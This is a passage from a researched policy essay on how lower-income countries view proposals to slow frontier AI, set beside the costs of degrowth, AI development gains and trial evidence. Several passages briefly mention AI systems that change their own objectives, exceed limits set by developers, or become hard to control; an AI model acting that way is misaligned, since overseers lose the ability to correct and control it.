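Pakistan's foreign minister came closest to endorsing a slowdown. He told the Security Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

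The Democratic Republic of Congo, the only low-income country in the table, wanted a larger role in making the rules. Its foreign minister objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not helped to write. Its prime minister backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity and brought up the country's cobalt, which electronics manufacturers need. South Africa's minister also linked AI to Africa's minerals, and both countries were reminding richer ones that these minerals give them bargaining power.

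Rich countries made similar demands. Barbados, which the World Bank (2025) classes as high-income, wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and South Korea wanted nobody excluded from AI's basic benefits. Whether a country wants a say therefore seems to depend more on being outside the small group that leads in AI than on being poor.

The bluntest rejections came from countries outside the lower-income groups. US President Donald Trump called concern about AI a "hoax" and rejected any international scheme to govern the technology, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control of innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised tax incentives, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents. His argument rests on distrust of government, which is found among people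 at every income level.

These eleven statements are a small selection from 128 delegations, and Jahangir and Hendrix deliberately left out most Western governments and China. The statements show that poorer countries disagree with one another, but not how many take each side.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

An earlier declaration helps test how far income explains these positions. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments signed a text on frontier AI that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", Computer Weekly reported. The signatories included the United States and China, as well as India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, then a low-income country. Some governments of poorer countries were thus willing to sign a warning of catastrophe when invited, but most were not there. The University of Cambridge published a commentary at the time that warned against leaving AI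 to a few rich countries while the rest of the world lived with the results.

The American and Nigerian governments both changed their emphasis after the Bletchley summit, though neither country had changed income group. The United States had a new administration by then, while Nigeria still had the same president. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, had secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, according to TVC News, and the French hosts gave the meeting a strongly pro-business tone. The summits therefore turned away from safety while meeting in a rich country, a year before a lower-income country first hosted one.

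That host was India, which held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The name emphasized what AI could do for people, as had most of Africa's joint statements. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. The African Union's strategy, which its members endorsed in 2024, covers control over data, trustworthy infrastructure and ethical use. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that by April 2025 the African Union had helped 22 member states start drafting national strategies in line with its own.

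A government can hardly plan to slow frontier AI when nobody in its country builds it, so the absence of a slowdown from these African texts is little evidence of whether African leaders would welcome one elsewhere. The texts do show where those leaders put their effort. The former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar put the order of priorities more bluntly at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where the Chinese government was courting poorer countries with offers of training and infrastructure. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes him as saying that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first have to be able to seize the opportunities.

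The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that same month, avoided the problem of selective invitations. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted guaranteed access for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons. Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists the demands two coalitions of campaigners from poorer countries made there, including publicly owned computing power and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, borrowed from the climate convention. The coalitions objected to the power of American and Chinese companies. They don't represent any government, but their demands are similar to Pakistan's.

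South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further than most leaders of countries outside the high-income group. On 13 September he proposed that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and South Africa, create an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that he listed dangers that AI developers themselves describe, including help with biological weapons and systems that people may struggle to control, and said that leaders should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". On 21 September he signed the Finnish-Norwegian call.

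The other BRICS leaders did not go as far as he did. MK wrote in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer that their joint declaration covered access, safety, security and cooperation but contained no restraint on frontier development. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed cooperation on open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. MK thought India had missed an opportunity and wanted it to propose a temporary pause, with outside inspectors inside the companies and a fixed date for review. But MK argued that a pause would freeze the existing hierarchy unless India also secured wider access and public computing power.

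### China's answer to the slowdown proposals

China has the most to lose from such a freeze, because its companies are close enough to the American leaders to hope to overtake them. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when American executives proposed a slowdown in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea within days as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy.

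Chinese government advisers gave a fuller answer in Hong Kong on 2 December. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new capabilities, and had disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, replied that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back because of "one concern or another".

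Gao did allow an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are the systems that people who fear losing control of AI worry about most. His rule would restrict frontier models if they turned out to have such abilities, so he and Amodei disagree partly about how close the danger is.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to a handful of executives setting the pace of AI development and wanted evidence and markets to decide it. He recommended treating AI like civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with innovation. This approach is still compatible with the testing in the Finnish-Norwegian call, because aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when an AI model will exceed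 the limits they have set for it.

These men advise the government but do not decide its policy. They agreed with the ministry on the main point, however. The ministry's complaint was about who would stay ahead, and neither it nor the advisers argued that China is too poor to be cautious.

### Four explanations for where governments stand

Income explains some of the pattern. Rich countries signed the September call at a higher rate than others, and leaders of lower-income countries talked more about access than about catastrophe. But income does not explain why the United States, one of the richest countries, rejected the whole idea, or why Kenya and Nigeria, which are in the same income group, took different positions.

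Having frontier laboratories explains the absence of the United States and China better than income does. Mandatory tests would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies and would have little effect on industry in countries such as Iceland or Kenya. Potential losses also predicted countries' positions on the ozone treaty better than income did. But this does not explain why the governments of Nigeria and Argentina, which have no frontier laboratories to protect, were among the more hostile. And in the United States, the people running the laboratories wanted to slow down while the president called the danger a hoax, so national rivalry or ideology must matter more there than the companies' wishes.

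Stanciuc also lists the UK, France, Japan and India among the AI powers that had not signed by 22 September. The first three had initiatives of their own, which gave them less reason to join Finland's and Norway's, so their absence is poor evidence of opposition. Britain's prime minister was hoping to broker a global agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. France produced its own declaration in November, and Japan was promoting principles it had launched earlier and planning a summit.

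Alignment with Washington or Beijing explains even less well who signed. GovConExec names 13 countries that have joined the United States in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI. Five of them signed the September call at launch (Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) and eight did not. The call was launched a day before Trump's speech at the UN, but the American position had been clear since Paris. Membership of BRICS did not keep South Africa or the United Arab Emirates from signing. The Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, so loyalty to either power could not have determined whether they signed.

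Many of the objections fit a hope of catching up. That hope accounts for India's insistence on its own models, Enkhbayar's wish to seize opportunities before regulating, and China's suspicion that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. It also explains why the same government might accept one form of caution and resist another. A latecomer can still catch up if every developer has to pass a safety test, but might not be able to if computing power is capped at current levels and the leaders have already trained their best models and kept them.

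Governments that want to develop AI can also support testing it. In March 2026, ministers from Canada and Norway agreed to explore joint work on computing capacity and on frontier models with safety built into their design, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). Both countries signed the September call six months later.

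Countries that hope to catch up tend to be poorer, so this motive could produce a similar pattern to the luxury-good mechanism. Negotiators could tell the two apart by what they had to offer to win a government's agreement. Guaranteed access to the best existing models would satisfy a government that fears being shut out, but not one that refuses to wait for better models because its people value the gains more than the added safety. Pakistan's and MK's stated objections are both about being shut out.

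### What a signature costs

When Norwegian radio asked what an appeal changes, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool, because frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. For the same reason, most governments could sign an appeal without having to stop any project of their own, and a speech at the UN commits them to even less.

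Governments can also misstate their views in speeches. Leaders who want investment from American companies may play down the danger, and those who want money for computing power may exaggerate their willingness to cooperate. Finland, Norway and Kenya have not yet had to choose between caution and something they badly want. Under the November declaration, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised to provide ways to shut models down, but the French Center for AI Safety said the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

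Governments can also take steps that require them to give something up. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wants every country to license developers and bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. If Kenya's government kept out an untested model that Kenyan hospitals and businesses were asking for, that would be far better evidence of caution in a lower-income country than its president's signature. If it let the model in, its officials might still believe AI is dangerous but doubt that a ban in one small market would reduce the danger.

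## What shrinking rich economies would do to poorer ones

A contraction in rich economies would affect poorer countries even if they were exempt from degrowth, because rich economies buy their exports, employ their emigrants, give them aid, lend them money and develop much of their technology. Kenya's government, for example, can decide whether to allow an AI model into the country, but it can't control how many Kenyan flowers Europeans buy. If the losses from a contraction were large and nobody compensated for them, poorer countries could not bear them.

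### Lost export sales

In a hypothetical country, exports equal 30 percent of GDP, and half of them go to rich countries. If those countries cut their imports by 10 percent, the direct loss is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 1.5 percent of GDP. The loss falls to 1.2 percent if imported materials, such as cloth for shirts, make up a fifth of the value of the exports. It grows if garment workers who lose their jobs also buy less from local shops.

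In the recession of 2009, output in advanced economies fell by more than 3 percent and their imports by about 12 percent. Growth in emerging and developing economies dropped from over 8 percent in 2007 to under 3 percent in 2009. Mexico, which exports mostly to the United States, shrank by about 5 percent, while China and India kept growing. Falling commodity prices and a credit freeze caused part of the harm, and a planned contraction might avoid both. But demand from rich countries recovered in 2010, and under degrowth it would stay low.

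The losses would also be uneven within countries. *Tariffs and Labor Markets* (Ernst, Michelena and Bertin, 2025) models a different cause of lost trade, the American tariff increases of 2025. In its worst case, more than 23 million jobs disappear worldwide, and over 80 percent of the losses fall on informal and low-skilled workers, who rarely have unemployment insurance.

### Remittances, aid, debt and technology

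Migrants send home about three times as much money as poorer countries receive in official aid. These remittances fell by only about 5 percent in 2009, because most migrants kept their jobs. A country where remittances are worth 10 percent of GDP would lose 0.5 percent of GDP from a fall of that size. Honduras, where they are worth about a quarter of GDP and come mainly from the United States, would lose more than twice that share. Degrowth would also change which migrants earn well, because construction would employ fewer of them while hospitals and care homes might employ more.

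How much aid rich countries give depends more on politics than on the size of their economies. They give roughly 0.3 percent of their national income, so a country whose income fell by 4 percent could keep its aid constant by raising the share to about 0.31 percent. But Our World in Data's *The economies that are home to the poorest billions of people* points out that most rich countries are unwilling to meet even the UN's target of 0.7 percent. A government that had asked voters to consume less might find aid harder to defend.

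Lower exports make foreign debt harder to repay. If the invented country owes dollar payments worth 6 percent of GDP each year, those payments take a fifth of its export earnings, and 21 percent after the fall in sales. A weaker currency is the bigger danger, because if it loses a fifth of its value, every dollar of debt costs 25 percent more in local money. But degrowth could also help borrowers, since shrinking economies may invest less and so push interest rates down, as happened after 2009.

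Technology is the slowest channel and the hardest to measure. Poorer countries use vaccines, seeds and solar panels that richer ones paid to develop. If profits and tax revenues fell in rich countries, those countries might fund less research. But degrowth need not stop technical progress, since a government could fund medical research while its car industry shrank.

### Models of a Northern contraction

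Few economists have modelled these effects together. *A broader landscape of post growth pathways*, a review of 60 modelling studies, lists inequality between North and South among the neglected subjects.

The newest model, in *Post-growth and the North-South divide* (Leoni, Jackson and Jackson, 2026), tracks money between two regions, counting every payment by one sector as income for another. The North puts falling caps on the resources it uses, including those in its imports, while the South tries to keep growing. The South then has a balance-of-payments crisis: it cannot earn or borrow enough foreign currency to pay for its imports and debts. Its currency falls, imported goods cost more, and public debt, unemployment and inequality rise. Good domestic policy can stabilise the North, but the South recovers only with money from the North, which raises global resource use and makes the North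 less stable.

The model in *Modelling Post-Growth and Trade* (Leoni, Jackson and Jackson, 2024) shows how such a crisis could develop. It cannot be used to estimate how large one would be in Ghana, because its two regions have identical structures and its numbers come mainly from developed countries. An earlier version of the model, in *Post Growth and the North-South Divide* (Leoni, Jackson and Jackson, 2023), produced only "somewhat lower development in the South".

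In *Macroeconomic implications for the Global South of a green transition*, Fevereiro and Lowe (2025) used real trade data instead. Their input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, which makes it possible to trace a fall in German car sales back through steel to Brazilian iron ore. They asked what would happen if high-income countries cut their material footprint, the raw materials behind everything they consume, by 10 percent. That is roughly the cut needed in the first five years of a path to sustainable use by 2050.

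In the degrowth scenario, rich countries buy about 12 percent fewer goods and the same amount of services. In the green growth scenarios, their industries need about 16 percent less material input per unit of output. Either firms keep the savings or customers get lower prices. The table gives average changes.

| Scenario | GDP, rich countries | GDP, other countries | Jobs, other countries | Trade balance, other countries (share of GDP) |
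|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrowth | −3.8% | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.9 points |
| Green growth, firms keep savings | +1.5% | −1.7% | −1.5% | −1.7 points |
| Green growth, prices fall | +0.4% | −0.7% | −1.5% | −0.5 points |

Degrowth is not clearly worse for poorer countries than green growth, which most critics of degrowth prefer. These critics usually compare degrowth with continued growth and no environmental limits instead. In all three scenarios, poorer countries lose customers for their raw materials, and when firms in rich countries keep the savings from efficiency, poorer countries lose more than they would under degrowth. If rich countries shifted spending from goods to services such as health care in the degrowth scenario, their own GDP and employment would rise, but poorer countries would still lose.

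Under degrowth, a poorer country's losses depend more on its exposure to trade than on how poor it is. India loses 0.5 percent of GDP and Brazil 0.3 percent, because most of their production serves customers at home. China loses 1 percent and the oil exporters of the Middle East 1.8 percent. The data show nine countries outside the high-income group individually, and only India among them is a lower-income country today. They combine Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria into a single "rest of Africa".

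Fevereiro and Lowe call their results illustrative. Their data are from 2011, and prices, exchange rates and investment do not respond to the shock in their model. A balance-of-payments crisis would make the losses bigger. Rising demand for battery minerals could make them smaller under green growth. Exporters would also find other customers over time.

The average loss is small enough for rich countries to cover. They produce a little over 60 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so replacing 1.1 percent of everyone else's GDP would take just under 0.7 percent of their own each year. That is about twice what they now give in aid, and they would have to pay it in addition to that aid. The claim that they could not afford to compensate poorer countries is therefore wrong, at least for a contraction of this size. It seems more plausible that they would not pay, because most of them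 have declined to meet an aid target of almost exactly this amount when their economies were growing.

### How much more the world would have to produce

A separate objection is that the world is too poor to stop growing. The economist Branko Milanovic made the best-known version in 2017, after arguments with advocates of degrowth, including Hickel, according to Hickel's 2020 response. Milanovic's piece, reprinted in 2025 as *The Illusion of “Degrowth” in a Poor and Unequal World*, takes degrowth to mean fixing world GDP at its level at the time. Without redistribution, that would permanently leave in poverty the 15 percent of people who then lived on less than $1.90 a day.

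For everyone to reach the median Western income of about $14,600 a year after tax, world output would have to be 2.7 times as large. If output stayed fixed and everyone received the world average of $5,500, people above that average would lose almost two-thirds of their income, and the richest tenth would lose 80 percent. Milanovic writes that factories, trains and schools in the West would then run for a third of their normal time.

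The result is similar with more recent figures. World GDP per person is now about $25,000 after adjusting for prices, and the average in high-income countries is a little over $60,000. Sharing output equally would cut the rich-country average by nearly 60 percent and more than double India's average.

Hardly any advocate proposes this, because the limit they want is on ecological damage. Milanovic's calculation is still a problem for them, because if every dollar of output did as much damage as it does now, limiting damage would also limit GDP. Poorer countries can grow within that limit only if rich ones shrink a great deal or if output becomes cleaner. Cleaner output is the decoupling that degrowth advocates doubt, and they still need some of it, though less than supporters of green growth do.

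In *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (Our World in Data, 2021), the site's founder, Max Roser, uses a poverty line of $30 a day, based on the standards of rich countries. Eighty-five percent of humanity falls below that line, but only 14 percent of Danes do. The average Ethiopian lived on $3.30 a day and the average Dane on $55, so Ethiopian incomes would have to rise nearly 17-fold to match Denmark's. If every country had Denmark's average income and its low inequality by 2100, total world income would be 5.1 times as large as in 2017.

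Even if income were shared equally, the world economy would have to grow for everyone to have $30 a day. Average income worldwide was about $16 a day in 2017, and Roser expects the population to grow by 44 percent. Total income would therefore have to reach 2.7 times its 2017 level (30 × 1.44 ÷ 16).

Roser's figure of 5.1 is based on his assumption that countries richer than Denmark reduce their average incomes to the Danish level. His calculation is therefore a strong argument against capping world output, but it doesn't show that Norway has to grow. Our World in Data also leaves open whether rich countries should aim for growth.

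Roser doubts that voters would accept large-scale redistribution between countries. Any money that was transferred would buy more in poor countries, where prices are lower. Milanovic (2024), in *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020*, puts the median income in the rich core at 22 times that of the poor periphery (excluding China) at market exchange rates, but at a little over 8 times after adjusting for prices. These ratios imply that a dollar buys nearly three times as much in the periphery, as long as the recipient spends it on local goods rather than imports such as medicine.

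### Decent lives with less energy

In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, Hickel and Sullivan (2024) reject the $30 line because what $30 buys depends on the price of necessities. They start instead from a list of goods and services that gives each household of four 60 square metres of living space, a fridge, a cooker and a laptop. The list also includes a phone for everyone over ten, and clean water, health care, schooling and transport for everyone.

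This takes 14.7 gigajoules of energy per person a year with the most efficient technology available. For the 8.5 billion people expected in 2050, the total is 125 exajoules (a billion gigajoules each), or 30 percent of what the world used in 2019. With good technology that is already widely used, the share is 44 percent. The materials required are 29 to 42 percent of current use. The lower figure assumes vegetarian diets, more apartment buildings and a shift of more than half of current car travel to public transport.

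These standards would be a large improvement for most people. Hickel and Sullivan cite research in which 96.5 percent of people in low- and middle-income countries lacked at least one item on the list. Many residents of rich countries would face a steep cut in living standards, although the plan leaves surplus energy that could provide more than the minimum.

The argument relies heavily on prices. Hickel and Sullivan measure extreme poverty by whether people can afford a basic basket of food, fuel, clothing and shelter. On that measure, an average of 5.6 percent of Chinese people were extremely poor between 1981 and 1990, compared with 51 percent in India, which had a similar income per person. The Chinese rate then rose as high as 68 percent in the 1990s, when market reforms raised the price of necessities. The World Bank's income-based method shows extreme poverty in China falling from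 88 percent in 1981 to zero by 2018.

China's record is good evidence that cheap public provision can make a low income go further. But a low official price helps only people who can buy at that price, and rationing may have kept some from doing so. Hickel and Sullivan reply that other social indicators support their account. Governments with little tax revenue also find it harder to pay for cheap housing and clinics.

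Their political assumptions are at least as demanding as Roser's. Governments would have to plan which industries expand, suspend patents where necessary and move labour and materials from casinos and fast fashion to homes and hospitals. Hickel and Sullivan allow for some inequality by adding 40 percent to the minimum, but actual inequality is much greater. In *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025) calculated that decent living would take 22 gigajoules of energy per person if everyone received exactly the minimum, but 43 if each country stayed as unequal as it is now and its poorest tenth still had enough. The world currently uses 55 gigajoules per person.

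India uses 17 gigajoules of energy per person and would need about 38. At current rates, it will not get there until after 2050, and Bangladesh will not until after 2080. Millward-Hopkins and his co-authors call growth in energy and material use "essential" in the countries that use least. Hickel and Roser agree that the poorest economies must grow. They disagree about whether the world economy as a whole must grow too, and the answer depends largely on how much redistribution is thought possible.

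Labour could be a tighter limit than energy. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) estimates that decent living would take a 26-hour working week, using production data from 2012 and assuming people work 40 of their 50 potential working years. A more generous "good life" would take 53 hours a week, longer than most people in rich countries work now.

### Labour and materials drained from the South

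Hickel's case that degrowth is anti-colonial rests partly on the claim that poorer countries lose more than they gain from trade with rich ones. Economists who study "unequal exchange" count the hours of work that go into traded goods. If a poor country exports shirts that took 100 hours to make and receives a machine that took 20, it has given up 80 hours net. Those hours are worth €1,600 at a Northern wage of €20 an hour, but €160 at a local wage of €2.

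*Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, by Hickel and his co-authors, applies this method to the whole world and estimates that the North gained 826 billion hours of labour from the South in 2021, after allowing for differences in skill and sector. At Northern wages, those hours would have cost €16.9 trillion. An earlier paper, *Imperialist appropriation in the world economy*, adds materials, land and energy, and values the total for 2015 at $10.8 trillion in Northern prices.

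The physical flows are less controversial than the monetary values placed on them. *No drain, no gain?* objects that the method assumes Southern and Northern workers are equally productive and the two regions export similar things. If a worker with an old machine makes a quarter as many shirts per hour as one with a new machine, each of the first worker's shirts would cost four times as much in wages if both were paid the same hourly rate. Some of the wage gap then reflects equipment rather than unfair prices, and the method cannot show how much. The total also depends heavily on the method. Hickel, Sullivan and Zoomkawala, in *Plunder in the post-colonial era*, compared exchange rates instead and arrived at $2.2 trillion for the latest year, about a fifth of the figure for 2015.

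Even if the larger figures were right, the South would not automatically gain from exporting less. If a seamstress in Bangladesh loses her job because Europeans buy fewer shirts, she can become a nurse only if somebody trains and pays her. Her clinic would also need imported equipment, which shirt exports used to pay for. In Fevereiro and Lowe's model, lower Northern demand leaves workers in poorer countries unemployed. The hours they no longer spend on exports would benefit people there only if governments could find the money to employ them.

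### Avoided climate damage

Poorer countries would also gain from a cooler climate, because many are already hot and depend on farming, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that one degree of warming lowers world GDP by 12 percent, several times what most earlier studies found. Another prominent estimate from that year, by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues in Nature, was withdrawn in December 2025 because faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted it.

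Rich countries emit about 15 billion of the world's 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If a 10 percent contraction cut those emissions by a tenth for 25 years, it would, on a rough calculation, avoid about 37 billion tonnes and prevent just under 0.02 degrees of warming. By Bilal and Känzig's figure, world GDP would then be 0.2 percent higher at the end of the period. If hot, poor countries suffer twice the average damage, they would gain 0.4 percent, less than half of the 1.1 percent they lose through trade in Fevereiro and Lowe's degrowth scenario.

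This comparison understates the case for degrowth in some ways. The cooler climate would last for centuries, while exporters could adapt within a decade or two, and GDP leaves out most of the harm from heatwave deaths. But green growth that cut emissions by the same amount would protect poorer countries just as much, so the climate benefit favours degrowth only if cleaner technology cannot deliver those cuts while rich economies grow.

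## What slower AI would cost poorer countries, and what it would protect them from

Under degrowth, poorer countries would lose sales they already make, while slower AI would mostly deprive them of gains that have not arrived yet. Estimating the loss from slower AI therefore means guessing what AI would otherwise have done. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives one very hopeful answer, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

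### A century of development in a decade

Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Training enough doctors, farm advisers and business specialists could take generations, and the World Bank argues that AI could give people some of that expert knowledge much sooner. For that to happen, it says, governments would have to act quickly to provide reliable power, internet access, skills and competent institutions, and someone would have to adapt the tools to local languages and needs.

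The World Bank's growth figures are much more modest than the phrase, which is not a growth forecast. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that developing economies can sustain from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year during the 2020s. After ten years at the higher rate, they would be about 8 percent larger than otherwise. In the same scenario, growth in advanced economies triples, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. The World Bank also accepts that definitive evidence of faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale is hard to find.

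The World Bank (2026) gave four figures for jobs when it published the report in August. The last row of the table shows the remainder.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate them | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make them more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Little or no effect | 79.3% | 67.1% |

In poorer countries, AI could help with between three and four jobs for every one it puts at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries.

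These figures come from an index of what generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, could do. Researchers used surveys and expert judgement to score whether AI could perform the tasks in a Polish list covering each occupation. They sorted occupations into high, medium and low exposure and worked out how many people do each kind of job in 137 countries. The World Bank treats high exposure as a risk of automation and medium exposure as a chance of higher productivity, but nobody measured either outcome. A looser cut-off between the groups would have given larger shares.

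An index like this also assumes that a bookkeeper in Kenya does much the same work as one in Poland. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, explain that exposure measures probably understate the difference between rich and poor countries, because similar occupations in poorer countries involve fewer tasks that suit AI, and many workers there have no computer or internet connection. The 16.2 percent figure is therefore probably too high as a guide to gains in the next few years. It could be too low in the longer run, because the index covers only tasks that people already do.

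### What the 4 percent for Africa depends on

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could bring sub-Saharan Africa a gain of about 4 percent of GDP over ten years. For each sector, it multiplies the share of the work that AI can help with, the share of firms or workers that use it, and the saving when they do. For example, if AI could help with a fifth of the work, and a tenth of firms used it and saved a tenth of their costs on that work, productivity would rise by 0.2 percent (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). If three-tenths of firms used it, the gain would be 0.6 percent. The method then adds the extra investment that higher productivity brings.

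Under current conditions, the estimate is only 0.2 percent for productivity and 0.4 percent for GDP over the whole decade. The 4 percent estimate is for a scenario in which governments remove the main obstacles.

| Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 |
| Adoption rises to the level of richer regions | +0.8 |
| AI raises productivity in farming | +0.8 |
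| AI spreads to other sectors it barely reaches now | +0.3 |
| High-adoption scenario | 2.1 |

With the added investment, a 2.1 percent rise in productivity raises GDP by 4 percent. With γ set to 1, the acceptable-risk formula in the economic models implies that a poor person would accept only about a 1 percent chance of extinction for a permanent 4 percent rise in consumption. But the IMF method leaves out inventions that AI might help people make, so its GDP estimate would be far too low if AI greatly accelerated science.

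### Existing tools and new models

Most of the African gain depends on the spread of AI. Faster adoption and better farming account for 1.6 of the 1.9 points between the two scenarios, and AI tools that advise farmers already exist. The World Bank puts much of its hope in "small AI", which includes models that run offline on a phone and voice or text services for basic phones. One such tool, Nuru, works offline and did better than agricultural advisers at recognising diseased leaves.

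A pause on frontier AI need not stop any of this. Developers could keep adapting models that companies have released for anyone to download. Of about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries, 84 percent adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers, while fewer than 1 percent try to advance the technology itself.

The World Bank also compares scenarios for 2035. Fast technical progress would roughly quadruple the share of jobs in poorer countries that AI can affect, while fast adoption would multiply the share of people using AI by nearly 20. The World Bank concludes that adoption will matter more, but the comparison favors adoption because so few people use AI now that a large multiple is easy to reach. Both results also follow from growth rates the World Bank assumed. Its fast-progress scenario includes AI that can do manual work in farms and factories, which employ far more people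 in poorer countries than offices do. A halt would prevent those gains and any job losses that came with them.

The best argument against a pause is that today's cheap AI tools grew out of models that were recently the most advanced. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost about $20 with the model behind the first ChatGPT. By late 2024, it cost $0.07 with a model of similar ability. An advice service that handled 1,000 tokens a day for each of a million farmers would have seen its daily bill fall from $20,000 to $70. A halt on larger models in 2020 would have prevented ChatGPT and the chatbot tutors that followed it, and nobody at the time could have listed what poorer countries would lose. New models can also spread quickly. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

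Prices could keep falling during a halt, depending on its terms. Cheaper chips and small models trained to approach the performance of large ones can lower the cost of an existing capability without creating a new one. Companies might also compete harder on price if they could not compete on capability. But a strict cap on computing power could also restrict developers who only wanted to make existing capabilities cheaper.

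Free models may also fall behind. The share of notable new models that anyone can download fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. If every developer obeyed a halt, free models would have time to catch up, though some companies might still keep their best work to themselves.

Delaying AI could hurt poor people most in medicine, because malaria and tuberculosis kill mainly in poorer countries and drug companies have little commercial reason to study them. There are no good estimates of how much future models would contribute to this research. The World Bank points out that a company using AI to find new medicines may still lack the capacity to run clinical trials. If trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI would delay treatments by less than a year.

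### What trials in poorer countries have found

Studies of tools already in use give a better idea of what diffusion can do.

| Place | Tool | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Maths tutor by text message, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | Nearly a year of extra learning, for about $5 a pupil | World Bank |
| Nigeria | Chatbot tutoring in secondary schools for six weeks | Gains equal to about two years of schooling | Schindler and colleagues |
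| Kenya | Chatbot for mothers, in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often | World Bank |
| Kenya | AI support for clinical staff, nearly 40,000 patient visits | 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment | Schindler and colleagues |
| Kenya | Business adviser on WhatsApp | Strong businesses improved, weak ones did worse | World Bank |

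The schooling results are impressive, but they are measured in "years of schooling", meaning the amount pupils normally learn in a year. That may be very little in a region where 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The gains may also fade after a short programme ends.

The Kenyan AI business adviser shows how a useful tool can widen inequality. Owners of struggling businesses tended to follow its generic advice even when it did not suit them, while successful owners questioned it until they got specific advice. A more capable model might produce better questions unprompted, but basic training in using the existing one might help as much.

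For farming, Schindler and colleagues cite randomised trials in five African countries in which digital advice raised yields by up to 15 percent, though digital advice need not involve AI. A study of an AI service that sends text messages found a 16.6 percent rise in yields and a 23 percent rise in farm income over one season, but it compared users with similar non-users instead of assigning the service at random. Farmers who sign up for advice may already be more ambitious.

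Other tools have failed. A model built in Britain to assess suspected Covid-19 patients became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, and an eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. Successes may also be more likely to be published than failures. Reviewers of 9,762 studies of AI in health care found only 17 that came from low-resource settings and gave causal evidence of how AI affected health, quality of care or efficiency.

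### What keeps the gains small now

The World Bank estimates how many internet users in each income group had used ChatGPT by April 2025.

| Income group | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

The figure for upper-middle-income countries is too low because people in China mostly use other services. Mahler and colleagues report that even when researchers count several AI services, fewer than 10 percent of working-age people use AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa. The table also understates the gap between whole populations, because fewer people in poorer countries are online.

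Poor access to power is the most basic obstacle to using AI. About half of sub-Saharan Africa's people lack reliable electricity, and 78 percent of firms report routine outages. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15 percent of an average person's budget, and food takes about 60 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of people in those countries had basic digital skills in 2023. In the short run, a delay in new AI models would not hurt a village school without power, because it cannot use the existing ones.

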